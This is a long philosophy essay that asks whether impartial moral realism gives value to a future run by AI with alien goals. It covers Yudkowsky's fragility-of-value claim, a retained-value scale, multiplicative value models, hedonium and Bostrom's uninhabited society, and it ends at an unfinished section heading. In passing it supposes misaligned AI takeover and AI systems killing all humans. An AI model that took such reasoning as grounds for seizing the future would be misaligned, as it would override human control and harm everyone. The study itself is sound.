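# Impartial moral realism and the value of a future run by AI with alien goals

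## The claim that value is fragile and the realist's objection

The fragility of value is the claim that if slightly wrong values shape the future, the future loses nearly all its worth. It comes from writing about the risk that AI systems might one day steer civilisation towards goals that humans do not share. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of advanced AI, named the claim and gave its best-known statement in his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*.

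The claim raises an old dispute in moral philosophy over whether things are good because people value them or good regardless. Someone who thinks happiness or knowledge is good wherever it occurs seems to have a reason to reject Yudkowsky's conclusion, since any happiness or knowledge AI systems had would then be good, however strange their goals.

An alien goal is a final aim (something an agent wants for its own sake) that humans don't share and wouldn't come to share on reflection. In an alien-run future, agents with alien goals, usually AI systems, set the long-term course of events, while in a human-run future, humans or their chosen successors do.

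### A forecast and an evaluation

Yudkowsky wrote in the central sentence of his essay that any future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goal system that shapes it has "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". By metamorals he seems to mean the higher standards by which people criticise and improve their morals. Yudkowsky's sentence combines two claims that need different kinds of support.

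One part of the claim is Yudkowsky's forecast that agents without human values would, "with very high probability", build something dull and pointless. His basic reason is that valuable things appear because some agent values them and acts to bring them about. A paperclip maximiser, his stock example of a machine with a single simple goal, takes whichever action leads to the most paperclips and has no goal that favours art or friendship.

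Yudkowsky did not expect the missing values to reappear on their own. He argued that a capable mind need not get bored, though many people suppose it must because curiosity is so useful. In his view, only a limited amount of exploration is useful, so an efficient agent searches until further search is no longer worthwhile and then repeats the best option it has found indefinitely. The human desire for a steady supply of novelty for its own sake is a particular product of evolution. He also rejected the hope that a very intelligent machine would notice that its goals were defective and rewrite them. An agent needs a criterion of improvement to change for the better, and the criterion that humans have in mind physically exists only in human brains.

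The other claim is the evaluation that the worlds in the forecast are worth almost nothing. Yudkowsky supported it by imagining three minds, each with nearly all of human value but missing one part. He wrote that there is more than one part whose omission would destroy all value, though this is not true of every part.

A reader can accept either claim and reject the other. Someone might agree that AI systems would fill the galaxies with one endlessly repeated pleasure, but consider this an excellent outcome. Someone else might agree that a universe of paperclips is worthless, but expect AI systems that learned from human writing to pursue something more interesting. The word "dull" makes the two claims hard to tell apart, because calling a world dull both describes it and judges it to be bad.

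Yudkowsky's essay imagines a cosmopolitan opponent who can picture a galaxy of agents quite unlike humans and is happy to let them have it. Yudkowsky does not object to a civilisation of beings with pleasures he could not empathise with and life stories he could never understand. He writes that this is how the future looks "if things go right", so he does not tie value to human bodies or customs. He first disagrees with the cosmopolitan about what would happen if we let go of human values, because he predicts that the strange and wonderful galaxy would not arrive.

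The cosmopolitan presumably wants sentient beings who enjoy varied experiences, and who learn, discover and choose freely. Yudkowsky also argued that these standards feel universal, but that human brains represent them just as they represent the values that people dismiss as merely human. That seems right, but a realist can accept it and reply that a valued thing can occur in minds that don't represent it as valuable. Even if only humans believe that pleasure is good in every creature, other creatures may still feel pleasure.

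### Realism, impartiality and the theories of the good

An axiology is a theory of which things or outcomes are good, and how good they are. One traditional question in axiology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory*, is whether the things that have value are psychological states or objective states of the world.

Realism and subjectivism answer a further question, about what makes an axiology correct. In *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) defines moral realism as the view that there are objective facts about value, true independently of what anyone thinks. Anthropocentric subjectivism is the view that human attitudes determine what is valuable, so a future is good only as far as it matches them. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) notes that some philosophers drop "objective" from the definition of realism, which makes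 subjectivism a weak form of realism. Here, "realism" always means the strong form.

Impartiality concerns whose good counts. Its classic statement is in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004). Sidgwick (1907) held that the good of one individual matters no more than the good of any other "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless there are special grounds for thinking that more good is likely to come about in one case than in the other. This exception matters for AI because minds of very different kinds may not have equal amounts of good, even though impartiality requires that equal goods count equally, no matter whose they are.

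Sidgwick also asked whether to count only human happiness or that of every being capable of pleasure and pain. He thought it "arbitrary and unreasonable" to leave out any pleasure of any sentient being. His view doesn't depend on what kind of body the being has or what it wants.

Impartial realism holds that some things are good whatever anyone thinks of them, and that they are equally good in whatever kind of mind they occur. A person can accept either idea without the other. A realist could believe that the objective facts favour human beings, and a subjectivist could find that human attitudes, properly examined, favour happiness in everyone.

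We still need a theory of well-being to settle which things are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes such a theory as an account of what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to useful for getting something else. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* traces the standard division of these theories into three families to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

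Hedonism is the view that only pleasant experience is good for anyone, and only unpleasant experience is bad. On this view, a mind that feels nothing has no well-being, whatever it achieves.

According to desire theory, a subject's life goes well to the extent that the subject gets what it wants. In the standard versions, a desire is fulfilled when the wanted state of affairs comes about, even if the subject feels no satisfaction or feels nothing at all.

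Objective-list theorists hold that several things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a being whether or not it wants or enjoys them. The lists vary, and whether a being without experiences could benefit from anything on them is a separate question.

Another view is that complexity is good in itself. On this view, an intricate and varied universe is better than a uniform one, even if nobody is there to see either. This is not a theory of well-being, because it places value in the structure of the world and not in how anyone's life goes.

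Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) observe in *No Easy Eutopia* that the three theories of well-being have similar implications for most practical purposes today. Money, health and education tend to make people happier, get them more of what they want and bring them more of the goods on the usual objective lists. But this agreement depends on how the world is now. A civilisation that can design minds could make beings that live in bliss without knowledge or friendship, or beings with every preference satisfied but few good experiences. An AI civilisation might well consist of such beings, so a realist who has not chosen among the theories cannot yet judge its value.

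### The two arguments in premises

The realist's objection to the fragility of value can now take a more exact form.

1. Some things are good whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. Any sort of mind can have these goods, and they are equally good in each.
3. An alien-run future would contain a great many minds that have them.
4. So an alien-run future would keep much of the value that the future could have had.

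The first two premises state impartial realism, and cases about AI are unlikely to change anyone's mind about them. Premise 3 is the one to test, because it concerns what an alien-run future would contain. Many clever machines would not be enough to make it true. A machine might reason without feeling anything, in which case a hedonist would not count it as a moral patient (a being whose good counts morally for its own sake), or it might feel mostly frustration. It might also be a moral patient on one theory of the good and a mere tool on another. Agents whose final aim is paperclips have no reason to create moral patients except where doing so helps them make paperclips, so the realist's argument still has to address Yudkowsky's forecast.

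The conclusion also does not follow from premise 3, because a future can contain an enormous amount of good and still contain only a small part of the good that was possible. To reach the conclusion, the realist needs the future to contain an amount of good comparable to the best that was possible.

The subjectivist's argument for fragility starts from the other side.

1. Human attitudes fix what is valuable.
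2. Agents with alien goals ignore those attitudes when they shape the future.
3. A future that such agents shape would match human attitudes hardly at all.
4. So almost nothing of value would remain.

This argument is a reconstruction, and Yudkowsky's own account of what moral words mean is more intricate than premise 1. Premise 3 is again the one that needs testing, if we grant premise 1 and accept that premise 2 is true more or less by the definition of alien goals, at least for agents with no other reason to satisfy human wishes. An agent can ignore a standard and still meet it by accident. More importantly, some human attitudes are about things other than humans. Plenty of people care whether animals suffer, and Yudkowsky himself welcomed the thought of a galaxy full of incomprehensible but flourishing strangers. If attitudes like these help determine what is valuable, the subjectivist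 cannot dismiss an alien-run future merely because its rulers have other aims, and must look at what that future contains, as the realist does.

### A scale for retained value

"Almost nothing" and "much" are too vague to compare, so numbers help. Moorhouse and MacAskill provide a scale on which extinction has a value of 0 and a best feasible future has a value of 1. A best feasible future is one that humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of how good the outcome could be. They call a future above 0.5 "mostly great" and one above 0.9 "near-best". A future's retained value is its place on this scale.

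A future F has a retained value of p if getting F for certain is exactly as good as a lottery that gives a best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. So anyone who gives an alien-run future a retained value of 0.3 must think it as good as a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. Many people who feel that such a future would be "fairly good" may realize, when they consider the lottery, that they do not know what number they meant.

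Futures worse than extinction score below 0. A score of −1 means that a coin flip between that future and a best feasible one is equal in value to extinction. In an illustrative table, Moorhouse and MacAskill put the worst feasible future at −1 on some moral views and at −10,000 on another. At −10,000, a 99.9% chance of the best feasible future would not make up for a 0.1% chance of the worst. A future run by AI with alien goals could therefore do far more harm to the realist's case if it were full of suffering minds than if it were empty.

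The scale measures shares, which can make ordinary descriptions of value misleading. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies that a civilisation from Earth could affect. On a linear view, twice the resources, used equally well, yield twice the value, so a future that retained a thousandth of the best could hold as much good as 20 million galaxies used in the best way. It would be absurd to call that amount "almost nothing", even though the phrase fairly describes the share. *Value is Fragile* gives no figure, but Yudkowsky's remark that one would not mourn the loss of such a future suggests that he meant the amount as well.

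The method assumes that any two prospects are comparable, which some moral views deny. A high score also would not make it permissible to hand over the future because, as Moorhouse and MacAskill stress, a moral view can rank outcomes without always recommending the best one. The scale does not presuppose realism, however. MacAskill suggests that where a realist speaks of the correct moral view, an antirealist can substitute "the preferences I'd have given some ideal reflective process". This refers to one person's preferences, while anthropocentric subjectivism appeals to human attitudes in general, and people's reflective preferences may differ. But it is close enough for both sides to use the same scale.

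The zero point is extinction, which Moorhouse and MacAskill define as an outcome in which the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place. Suppose that AI systems kill every human being and then build a civilisation across the galaxy. This counts as extinction only if the new civilisation is not morally valuable, which is the point in dispute. The death of humanity is therefore not enough to show that this future scores 0.

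MacAskill lists takeover by misaligned AI, alongside human extinction, among "roughly zero-value" futures. The scale does not imply this; it is a substantive judgement about what such systems would build. Elsewhere in the same series, MacAskill and Moorhouse allow that a society run by AI systems could be near-best if those systems converged on the right moral view and were motivated to act on it. But whether AI systems would discover moral truth and follow it is a separate question from what their future would be worth if they did not.

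## A future that lacks one human value

Yudkowsky imagines three minds that each lack one part of human value. They are useful tests of the realist's objection because they share the rest of our values. If impartial realism can justify valuing any future run by a mind with strange goals, it should be able to justify valuing at least one of theirs.

### Three near misses

The first mind lacks boredom, by which Yudkowsky means the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one highly optimised experience and replays it everywhere it can reach until the end of time.

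The second mind wants the feelings that humans most enjoy, but it doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but has done none of these things. *Value is Fragile* calls it "its own experience machine", after the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives its users any experience they like while they float in a tank. Yudkowsky adds that the future would have been good if the mind had pursued the real things along with the feelings.

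The third mind places no value on subjective experience. It makes genuine discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know whether such a mind was possible, because consciousness still confused him somewhat.

Two of these cases need clarifying before we can judge them. Yudkowsky complains that the second future is repetitive as well as false, since the mind only feels that it is meeting new things. But a mind could imagine a different discovery every day for a billion years, so we should picture the illusions as varied if we want to test the loss of real objects alone. In the first case, "highly optimised" doesn't specify what the mind optimised for. A mind with almost all human values might choose some mixture of tenderness, insight and beauty, which may not be the most pleasant experience that the same matter could produce.

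Yudkowsky writes in *Value is Fragile* that the future "becomes null", but he makes a milder claim in a companion essay, *In Praise of Boredom*. There he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities he would put first, and writes that losing just one of them would remove "most of the expected value of the Future". A future that lost most of its value could still have a retained value of 0.3 or 0.4.

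### Nine verdicts

The table lists a verdict for each mind on each theory of well-being, assuming that each mind controls most of the resources within reach and that well-being adds up across space and time.

| What the mind lacks | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective-list theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom (one experience replayed for ever) | High, and near 1 if the experience is the most pleasant one possible, because a repeat feels as good as the original | High, because the mind wants the replay and gets it | Low, because the replay brings pleasure but no new knowledge, achievement or friendship |
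| Concern for real objects (feelings of discovery and love with nothing behind them) | High, because an illusion can feel as good as the real thing | High, because the mind wants only the feelings and has them | Low, because pleasure is the only item on the usual lists that the mind has |
| Consciousness (real discoveries that nobody experiences) | Zero, because nobody feels anything | High if a being without experiences can have desires that count, otherwise zero | Partial if knowledge and achievement can benefit a being without experiences, otherwise zero |

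Desire theorists usually have a good explanation of what is bad about experience machines. A person who wants a real lover and gets an illusion has an unfulfilled desire, even if that person never finds out. This explanation doesn't apply to the second mind, because it never wanted a real lover. It has false beliefs, but a false belief isn't a frustrated desire. Removing a value from a mind therefore also removes the desire theorist's reason to say that the mind is missing something.

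Some desire theorists count only the desires that a subject would have if it knew all the relevant facts. This restriction doesn't help much here, because a mind without boredom could know everything about its endless replay and presumably still want it.

Counting satisfied desires causes more trouble. If the first mind has only one desire, to have this experience for ever, then a desire theorist who counts each desire once will find one satisfied desire in the whole universe. A theorist who counts satisfaction moment by moment, or who supposes that a new subject enjoys each replay, will find an astronomical amount of satisfaction. The "high" in the table is based on the second way of counting.

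The objective-list verdicts depend on how much weight pleasure has. Most lists include it, so a list theorist who simply adds up the goods should give the first two minds some credit. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future full of "happiness machines", beings in bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth, and suggest that on an objective-list theory such a future might lose almost everything of value. That conclusion depends on how the goods are weighted or combined, which a list alone doesn't specify.

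None of this depends on whether the person judging is a realist. A realist hedonist who thinks the first mind has found the most pleasant experience possible, and who gives its future a retained value of 0.95, would refuse to swap it for a 90% chance of the best feasible future and a 10% chance of extinction. A realist who thinks that novelty is objectively good, and that pleasure without it is worth very little, might give the same future 0.01 and would swap it for a 2% chance of the best feasible future and a 98% chance of extinction. Both believe in objective goods that count equally in any mind, but they disagree about whether novelty is one of them.

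The second realist also has to say what counts as repetition. *In Praise of Boredom* points out that nobody minds breathing over and over or living under the same laws of physics every day, and that a sensible person doesn't tire of learning from evidence and start believing things at random. But playing one level of a video game for ever is repetition, even if the pixels are a slightly different colour each time. Yudkowsky suggests that the novelty worth having lies between basic operations such as breathing and very general ones such as thinking, and that an activity is new if it teaches an insight one didn't already have. He also imagines aliens for whom a new shade of pixel would be novelty enough.

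This isn't a problem for Yudkowsky, because he is describing a human value. But a realist about novelty has to hold that one of these levels is right regardless of what anyone thinks. That seems harder to defend than the claim that pleasure is good, though perhaps not impossible.

### A universe of uniform bliss

Suppose the replayed experience is pure bliss, and the mind turns all the matter it can reach into machinery for producing more copies of that experience. Writers on the subject call such matter hedonium or orgasmium.

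MacAskill discusses this outcome in *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026), which presents a theory of how to value populations that he developed with Christian Tarsney. He argues that almost every existing theory of this kind recommends a monoculture. For example, if the value of a world is the sum of the well-being in it, we should find the life or experience that yields the most well-being per unit of resources and make as many copies of it as possible.

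This argument doesn't depend on hedonism. An objective-list theorist who adds up well-being in the same way should fill the galaxies with copies of one superb life, including its friendships and discoveries. Adding up well-being favours copying whatever is best according to the theory of well-being. So a critic who rejects hedonism because it recommends uniform bliss may find that an objective-list theory recommends uniformity too.

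Some hedonists readily accept uniform bliss. In the comments under *In Praise of Boredom*, one reader saw no reason not to "collapse … into orgasmium" after meeting other utilitarian obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere. Under *Value is Fragile*, another reader didn't share Yudkowsky's intuition about the replayed experience. *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good), reports that some of them consider such futures, including hedonium, highly positive, and that some would make them a goal. We can infer little from these remarks about how many people hold this view.

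The best argument that a pleasure keeps its full value when it is duplicated elsewhere appeals to the individual who feels it. If pleasure is good because of how it feels to that individual, an identical pleasure a million light years away makes no difference to its value, because it doesn't change the feeling. A reader of Forethought's newsletter made this point against MacAskill, arguing that if someone's well-being matters less because others have already had the same type, it seems to matter for the sake of a varied collection and no longer for that person's sake. The objection is stronger for pain. It is hard to believe that one victim's agony matters less because someone else has already suffered an identical agony.

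A hedonist can also try to explain away the dislike of uniform bliss. We imagine being bored as we watch it, though nobody inside it is bored, and we know that variety is useful in ordinary life. *The Reified Referent*, a critical response to MacAskill's theory, allows that variety could have instrumental value, for instance by aiding exploration. Its author cares more about reducing suffering than about increasing happiness, and worries that valuing variety could widen the range of experiences toward both greater suffering and greater happiness.

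Another commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* doubted that novelty is as central to human values as Yudkowsky supposes. This commenter wrote that plenty of people are content to keep winning in the same way year after year, and that they want a new car or a promotion mainly as a sign of status. Others replied that such lives look repetitive only from a distance, and that nobody living them plays the same level of the same game every day.

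Pluralists, who think that variety or truth is good in addition to pleasure, answer with pairs of cases that contain equal amounts of happiness. *Population ethics and the value of variety* compares ten equally happy people who are exactly alike with ten equally happy people who are all different. The second group seems more valuable to the paper's author. MacAskill compares a vast population of very good lives, all different, with a population that has the same total welfare but consists only of copies of the single best life.

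The debate over *The Saturation View* also includes a case about a single life. You can choose either an extremely long life with a wide range of wonderful experiences or the best possible moment repeated again and again. Anyone who picks the varied life on reflection seems to care about variety even where no other person is involved. A hedonist can reply that people who choose it are imagining that they would get bored, although the repeated moment is supposed never to go stale. *Against Against Boredom* objects to engineering boredom away because this would optimise for our feelings rather than our well-being. That is a fair statement of the pluralist position, but it can't persuade a hedonist, who thinks that well-being consists of feelings.

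MacAskill still gives copies some value. In his replies to comments, he wrote that "Two bliss-clones is a lot better than one!" On his theory, each further copy or near-copy adds less than the one before, so the trillionth blissful mind adds hardly anything, although the first few add a great deal. He considered grounding the theory in "Unification", roughly the claim that exact duplicates of an experience count only once. He found that, as in Yudkowsky's point about the pixels, this would favour a huge number of almost identical lives that differ only in trivial details, such as the shade of an object in the background.

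If MacAskill is right, a universe of uniform bliss probably has a low retained value even though everyone in it is as happy as possible. The newsletter's reader identified this drawback, and it seems serious. Anyone who thinks that a person's joy counts in full, however many others have felt the same joy, should side with the hedonist, or at least with those who add up well-being.

### Why a single loss might ruin everything

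A pluralist can think Yudkowsky's three minds are missing something important without agreeing that they would leave a future with almost no value. The second mind has no real friendships or discoveries, but it has pleasure, which still counts if the values of different goods add together.

Yudkowsky claims that more than one possible loss would destroy all value, and simply adding up the value of separate goods can't give that result. If one good made up 95% of the total, losing it would leave only 5%, but no second good could also make up 95%. The exception is a loss that removes other goods too, as the loss of consciousness removes pleasure. But boredom and concern for real objects could each vanish while the other remained. For either loss to leave almost nothing, the goods must combine so that a very low score on one cancels the rest. Multiplying the scores would do this, as would a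 rule on which a future is only as good as its worst feature.

Moorhouse and MacAskill propose modelling a future's value as the product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, so that a single flaw could spoil an otherwise wonderful future. A future of happy and free clones, with little diversity, could then fall far short of ideal. They compare this to a person whose life goes well in every respect except for chronic pain or severe depression. That person is one problem away from the best life feasible today, yet their well-being may be much closer to that of an average life.

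Their toy model takes five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each independent of the others. The value of a future is the product:

V = X₁ × X₂ × X₃ × X₄ × X₅

Each factor averages 1/2. Because the factors are independent, the average value is the product of their averages, (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.03. Three quarters of futures fall below 0.034, and the median is about 0.009. A few very good futures pull the average well above the median. The value at the 99.9th percentile is about 0.48.

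Moorhouse and MacAskill treat that last figure as the value of the best feasible future in this model, although they usually define the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile, which here is about 0.64. Dividing the model's values by 0.64 converts them to retained values. The average future then retains about 0.05 of what was possible, and only about 0.6% of futures count as mostly great.

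Adding the same five factors, then dividing by five to keep the total between 0 and 1, gives a very different result.

| | Factors multiplied | Factors averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the average future | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Value at the 99.99th percentile | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Retained value of the average future | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Retained value with four perfect factors and one at zero | 0 | 0.87 |

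The bottom row is Yudkowsky's kind of case, a future with everything except one value. Multiplying the scores for each value makes this future worth no more than extinction, while averaging them puts it close to the best that anyone could hope for. Even the average future counts as mostly great on the additive version, although the futures are the same in both versions.

So a good deal depends on whether multiplication is the right rule, which the toy model can't test because it assumes it. The exact numbers also deserve little trust, because they depend on how many factors there are and whether they are independent. With ten factors instead of five, the average value drops to about 0.001. A civilisation that cares about autonomy will probably also tolerate diversity, and links like this raise the average. If all five factors always had the same score, the average product would be 1/6, more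 than five times as high as when they are independent.

A hedonist can also accept multiplication and still welcome the endless replay. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, is already multiplicative in a sense, because even a cosmically large future is worth almost nothing if the wrong kind of being fills it. For a hedonist, the factors might be the quantity of resources in use, the share of them that supports conscious minds, and how pleasant those minds' experiences are. The first mind could score near the top on all three. The third mind scores zero on consciousness, so its whole future is worth zero. Losing novelty doesn't lower a future's value for the hedonist, because multiplication makes a future fragile only to the loss of things a theory already counts as good, and novelty isn't one of the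 hedonist's factors.

One critic of the model called it a major mistake to keep every factor between 0 and 1, because no future can then score below extinction. A future could be worse than extinction if people spread suffering wildlife across the universe, denied moral consideration to digital minds that can suffer, or punished wrongdoers far too harshly. Allowing negative factors wouldn't be enough to fix the formula, because two negative factors multiply to a positive number, so a future with two terrible features would count as good. The problem doesn't arise for Yudkowsky's three minds, since none of them suffers, but it would for a mind without boredom that settled on replaying a moment of agony.

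## A complex world with no one in it

The last of Yudkowsky's three minds makes real discoveries that nobody experiences. A whole civilisation could be like that. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how one might arise gradually without anyone intending it.

### How a civilisation could lose its inhabitants

In Bostrom's story, people copy their minds into computers. Engineers then learn to isolate parts of these minds, such as those that handle arithmetic or language, and firms rent out the best versions. A copied mind that rents a first-rate language module earns more than one that uses its own. Minds that insist on keeping all their own faculties, like people who knit their own cardigans, lose out over time. Modules built to a common standard work together more easily, so competition favours them too. Eventually there may be no complete minds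 left, only modules and vast colonies of modules, and perhaps none of these is conscious.

Bostrom described this outcome as a possibility, not a prediction, to undermine what he called the Panglossian view. On that view, evolution's long record of producing more complex and more valuable forms of life is a good reason to trust it in future. In his story, complexity keeps growing, and the final society is enormously rich and contains structures more intricate than anything that exists today, but nobody is there to benefit. He called it "uninhabited", and in *Superintelligence* (2014) he compared such a society to a Disneyland without children.

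Bostrom had no objection to minds made of silicon, as long as they were conscious and their welfare mattered. He supported this condition with the example of corporations and nation states. These are highly complex, but most people assume they feel nothing beyond what their members feel, and we don't hesitate to close down a corporation that benefits no one.

If all value lies in experience, the uninhabited society has a retained value of exactly 0, like the earlier future of the mind without consciousness, whether the machines occupy one planet or 20 billion galaxies. A hedonist should therefore swap the entire civilisation for a gamble with a one-in-a-trillion chance of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. The same is true of an objective-list theorist who thinks that only conscious beings can benefit from anything.

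All this takes the absence of consciousness as given; whether advanced AI systems would in fact lack it is a separate question.

### Goals without experience

Desire theorists face a harder decision, because the machines in such a society pursue goals and often achieve them. If having a goal is enough to have a desire, the society is full of beings whose lives go well, and its retained value could be very high.

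But it is hard to know which goal-directed systems have lives that can go well or badly. A thermostat registers that a room is too cold and acts until the room is warm. Few desire theorists would say that the thermostat's life is going well, or that we could do a lot of good by building a trillion thermostats and setting each to its room's current temperature.

One response is to require more structure, such as beliefs, plans and the ability to weigh one aim against another. This excludes the thermostat but not the most capable machines. Another response is to count only the desires of conscious beings, which seems more natural to many people because it is hard to see how anything could matter to a machine that has no point of view. But desire theory doesn't explain this restriction. According to desire theory, a novelist who wants people to read her books benefits when they do, even if she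 never hears about it. If she doesn't have to feel anything to benefit in this case, a desire theorist needs a further argument for why only beings that can feel are able to benefit at all.

In Bostrom's story, it is also unclear whose desires these are. A copied mind can hire an executive module that scans the mind's goals and manages its assets to serve them. If the mind later gives up its other faculties, the module may go on serving the goals of someone who no longer exists.

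### Moore's beautiful world

A realist might instead say that the machines' works are good in themselves, whether or not anybody sees them. G. E. Moore gave the classic argument for this kind of value in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He was arguing against Sidgwick, who also believed in objective goods, so realism alone can't settle whether unseen works have value.

Sidgwick claimed that nothing is good except in relation to human existence, "or at least to some consciousness or feeling". He thought that no one would consider it rational to make nature beautiful if nobody could ever contemplate it. He suggested that people who call beauty objective usually mean that one standard of beauty is valid for all minds, not that beauty exists apart from any mind.

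Moore replied in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of his book, by comparing two imaginary worlds. One is as beautiful as you can imagine, with mountains, rivers and sunsets, and the other is a heap of filth. Nobody lives in either world or ever could. Moore thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, and that we would have a duty to produce it if we could produce nothing better. He agreed that people who enjoyed the scenery would improve the world further. But Sidgwick's principle is false if the scenery adds any value merely by existing.

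The comparison is somewhat persuasive, but picturing a sunset is a way of contemplating it, and our preference may come from the pleasure of doing so. Moore also built the worlds around human taste, telling his readers to fill one with whatever they most admire and the other with whatever disgusts them. Even if he is right about the mountains, we have no particular reason to think that the structures machines build for their own purposes would be beautiful.

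Moore thought unseen beauty had far less value than the realist needs it to have. In the sixth chapter, *The Ideal*, he wrote that its value is "so small as to be negligible" compared with that of being conscious of beauty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, his later book *Ethics* (1912) implicitly denied that beauty alone has any value.

His principle of organic unities allows such a large gap, because it says that a whole can be worth more or less than you would get by valuing each part separately and adding up the results. If beautiful scenery has value a, bare awareness has value b, and the two together have an additional value c, the whole is worth a + b + c. With illustrative values of 1 for a, 1 for b and 998 for c, removing the observers takes away 999 of the 1,000 units, even though the scenery is unchanged.

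The philosopher Joshua Shepherd reads Moore as holding that goodness is in the world and that consciousness mainly gives people access to it. This reading fits the argument about the two worlds, but it fits Moore's ranking of goods less well, since almost everything he valued depends on consciousness.

Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher, extended moral concern further than Moore did. In his information ethics, set out in *The Ethics of Information* (2013), everything that exists can be described as an informational object, and every such object has some minimal worth that other moral claims can override. He calls the fundamental evil entropy, meaning the destruction or impoverishment of informational objects, not entropy in the physicist's sense. On this view, anyone who wrecked the uninhabited society would do something bad, even though nobody would suffer.

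But on Floridi's view a paperclip also has some worth. To rank the machine society above a heap of paperclips, we need to say how much richer one thing is than another. The worth Floridi assigns is also minimal and overridable, which is far less than a retained value of one half.

### Three measures of complexity

Mathematicians and physicists have several exact definitions of complexity, so we can check what someone who valued complexity for its own sake would have to prefer. Since the definitions apply to descriptions, suppose we describe each of four things with a long string of 0s and 1s: the first trillion digits of pi, the static on an untuned television, a galaxy tiled with identical paperclips, and a rainforest.

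The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here U is a fixed computer, p is a program for it, and |p| is the program's length in bits. Using a different computer changes the result by at most a constant. No general procedure can find the shortest program, so we have to estimate its length.

Random noise has the highest Kolmogorov complexity because there are too few short programs to produce most strings. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits. So fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. Almost any string you produce by tossing coins therefore has no description much shorter than itself. The digits of pi look just as random, but a program of a few hundred characters will print as many of them as you like.

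Anyone who valued Kolmogorov complexity for its own sake should therefore prefer static to a rainforest. They should also prefer that the forest burn and disperse as hot gas, because specifying the position of every molecule takes more bits for the gas than for the forest. Even the paperclips look simple only if we ignore the random motion of their atoms.

In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure that gives noise no credit. The logical depth of a string is roughly the time that a near-shortest program needs to print it. If we allow programs up to s bits longer than the shortest,

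Dₛ(x) = min { time(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s }

A string is very deep if its simplest explanation is a long process. Static is shallow because its shortest program contains a copy of the string and prints it. Paperclips are shallow because a short loop prints one after another. Pi is a little deeper because its program has to calculate. A rainforest is presumably very deep, because its simplest explanation seems to include billions of years of evolution, though nobody can prove that there is no shortcut.

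The physicist Murray Gell-Mann instead separated the regularities in a thing from its random details. Effective complexity is the length of a concise description of the regularities alone. In the formal version, which he developed with Seth Lloyd, we choose a set of strings, E, that has x as a typical member and makes K(E) + H(E) about as small as possible. Here H(E) is the number of bits needed to pick out one member of the set. The effective complexity of x is then K(E).

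| | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth | Effective complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trillion digits of pi | Very low | Modest | Very low |
| Television static | The highest possible for its length | Very low | Very low, because "a series of coin tosses" covers the regularities |
| Galaxy of identical paperclips | Low | Low | Low, because one design and a rule for placing copies are enough |
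| Rainforest | High, but lower than static of the same length | Very high, if evolution is its simplest explanation | High, if anatomy and ecology count as regularities |

Depth and effective complexity both rank the rainforest first, as most people would, but worthless worlds of other kinds can score higher. Suppose we number all the logic puzzles of some difficult kind and write a 1 for each that has a solution and a 0 for each that doesn't. A short program can print this table, but as far as anyone knows, only by slowly working through the puzzles. A galaxy covered in such answers, with nobody to read them, could have far greater depth than any forest.

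Effective complexity has a similar problem. A galaxy could be filled with paperclips in a trillion arbitrary shapes, with a million copies of each. If an accident that recurs often enough counts as a regularity, this galaxy has an immensely long list of regularities. The formal definition lets us avoid that result by treating the shapes as random. But much of a genome might then count as random too, so someone has to decide which regularities matter.

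### Loose measures and narrow targets

A realist who values complexity can try to fix how it is measured. For example, *Proposal: Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, a post on a forum about AI and rationality, suggests that we program an omnipotent machine to maximise the logical depth of the universe relative to a record of human history, divided by its depth without that record. Its author argued that a machine with this objective would not replace people with a very fast solver of logic puzzles, because doing so would greatly increase the denominator. Some readers doubted that even this measure would resemble human values.

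Whether or not the repair works, it removes the original appeal of complexity, which was that any sort of civilisation might produce it. A measure that includes human history is so specific that agents with alien goals, who have no reason to pursue it, would satisfy it only by luck.

Arbital's *Complexity of value* suggests that the difficulty is general. It discusses the philosopher William Frankena's long list of intrinsic goods and claims that many of them probably have no algorithmically simple definition that separates their valuable forms from their worthless ones. This claim is about how long a description of the good would have to be, and it doesn't imply that complex things have special value. The page concedes that nobody can establish the claim without first settling some questions in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what makes them true.

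So random static and tables of answers score high on a loose measure of complexity, while a future shaped by alien goals may well score low on a measure strict enough to exclude them. The realist can reply that a fairly wide range of things can still meet a strict measure, including things that weren't made to meet it. Rainforests are deep, for example, though evolution has no goal of producing depth. Bostrom's uninhabited society is intricate by stipulation, and it would probably score high on both depth and effective complexity. Anyone who thinks these properties are what make a future good should therefore rate it highly.

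The lottery from earlier is a good test of whether someone really thinks so. A person who admires complex things may hesitate to call this society as good as a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction. They may find that they care about complexity mainly when there is someone to explore it.

### Schmidhuber's compression progress

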